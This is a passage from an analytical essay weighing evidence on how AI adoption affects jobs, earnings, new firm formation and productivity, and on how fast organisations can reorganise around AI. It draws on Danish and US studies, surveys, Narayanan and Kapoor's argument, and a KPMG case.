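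The most precise null result comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used administrative records and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption. According to Esposito and Zhang, the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Output could still have risen, because a claims handler who saves an hour a week and spends it answering more letters works the same hours for the same salary. The study also covers the early years of chatbots, not current agents. It does show that workers could adopt AI without any noticeable change in their pay or hours.

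American studies have found a larger effect on young people. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to others. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 per cent. These findings are compatible with the Danish result, since an employer can keep its current staff on the same hours and hire fewer beginners. It is uncertain how much of the gap is due to AI, because technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic.

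Across whole industries, AI's effect on jobs is either absent or too small to detect. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, used official payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to language models had lost slightly more jobs at existing workplaces, but the difference was well within the margin of error. In their model, an efficiency gain that spreads over seven years cuts total paid hours by only 0.23 per cent at the worst point, so a gradual effect would look the same as no effect in these data. In the Census working paper, only 2 per cent of firms reported job cuts related to AI.

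New companies may give an earlier signal. Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more business formation in industries where AI could help most. A company founded in 2026 can design its work around AI from the start, like the newcomers who built their factories around electric motors. But many of the new businesses counted in these studies may never hire anyone.

Official productivity data are still mostly inconclusive. TechInformed describes a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. National figures are even harder to interpret. If the executives are right, AI will add just under half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Growth sped up by about three times as much in the mid-1990s, and economists still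 disagreed about how much of that increase came from computers.

### How long will reorganisation take?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can spread only as fast as people and organisations change, and that it spreads most slowly where errors have serious consequences. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that although 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

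The shallow use in most surveys fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well, but the figures for individual industries seem not to. By the Census Bureau's count, 27.6 per cent of health care businesses used AI in early October, against 24.6 per cent of all firms. In Gallup's survey, finance has the second-highest rate of daily use, at 29 per cent. But a clinic that drafts appointment letters with AI counts the same as one that chooses drug doses with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about tasks where errors have serious consequences, and much of a hospital's work is not of that kind. A fair test would compare how fast AI spreads to the two kinds of task within the same hospitals. Medical scans and driverless cars already offer some support for the claim, since developers in both fields have had to spend years proving that their systems work.

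Those who expect shorter delays have three main arguments. The first is that AI needs little new equipment. Electrification had to wait for factories to wear out, while people can use a language model on computers and phones they already own. This probably explains why so many people tried it so quickly. But large firms use AI much more than small ones, even though a subscription costs both about the same per person. This suggests that equipment was not the main obstacle, and that the remaining one is something large firms have more of, such as staff who can redesign a process.

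The second argument is that prices are falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose it costs $1 to have a model assess an insurance claim and $8 in employee time to check the result. After a year, the model costs 8 cents and the total has fallen from $9 to $8.08. The next year's price cut saves only another 7 cents. Cheaper models help much more where nobody has to check the answer, or where the developer spends the savings on extra computing that makes checking unnecessary. In McKinsey's survey, only about 20 per cent of respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI, so a lower price would not remove the main constraint for most organisations.

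The third argument is that AI agents may do part of the co-invention themselves. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a coding agent can write the software that connects a model to an old claims system. This seems to have begun. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided not to buy some piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. But agents are best at writing software, and are less help in persuading two departments to merge or deciding who is responsible when an automatic decision is wrong.

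Between 2025 and 2026, the share of McKinsey's respondents who said they were scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent at large organisations and stayed at 22 per cent at smaller ones. If agents could replace scarce specialists, smaller organisations should be starting to catch up, because they have the fewest specialists and so should gain the most. But this is only one year of one survey, and agents improved a great deal after it closed in June.

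Better evidence would be how long each organisation takes to go from first using AI regularly to having a process that depends on it. If that takes three years for firms that began in 2023 and one year for those that began in 2026, the people who expect shorter delays are right, at least about the third stage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if hospitals and banks soon let AI make consequential decisions without review, with good results. Their critics' case would be weaker if daily use doubled by 2028 but the share of employees who see their work as transformed stayed near 14 per cent.

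### Why speed does not prove generality

A narrow product can spread faster than any of the technologies in these comparisons. Home COVID-19 tests, which detect only one virus, reached a large part of the population within a few months. DAMO's COVID-19 model for CT scans was just as narrow and reached hundreds of medical institutions. Both spread because the need was urgent and they were easy to use. Electricity was far more general than either but took decades to spread through factories.

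The variety of tasks in OpenAI's records is more relevant than the speed of adoption, and it shows that ChatGPT is not a product for one job. But a tool can help every industry in the same way, as the light bulb did. Chatterji and colleagues found that people in different industries sent ChatGPT a similar mix of messages, with writing, technical computer work and communication at the top in every industry. If AI is leading industries to invent things of their own, those mixes should become less alike over the next few years.

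*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consultancy KPMG bought a standard AI assistant from the software company SAP in 2025 and gave it 200,000 pages of records from past projects that had moved clients to new software. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG trained no model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant. Most of the work was deciding which of three million documents to include. The Census Bureau's survey would count KPMG as one firm that uses AI, the same as a firm where someone had asked a chatbot to shorten an email.
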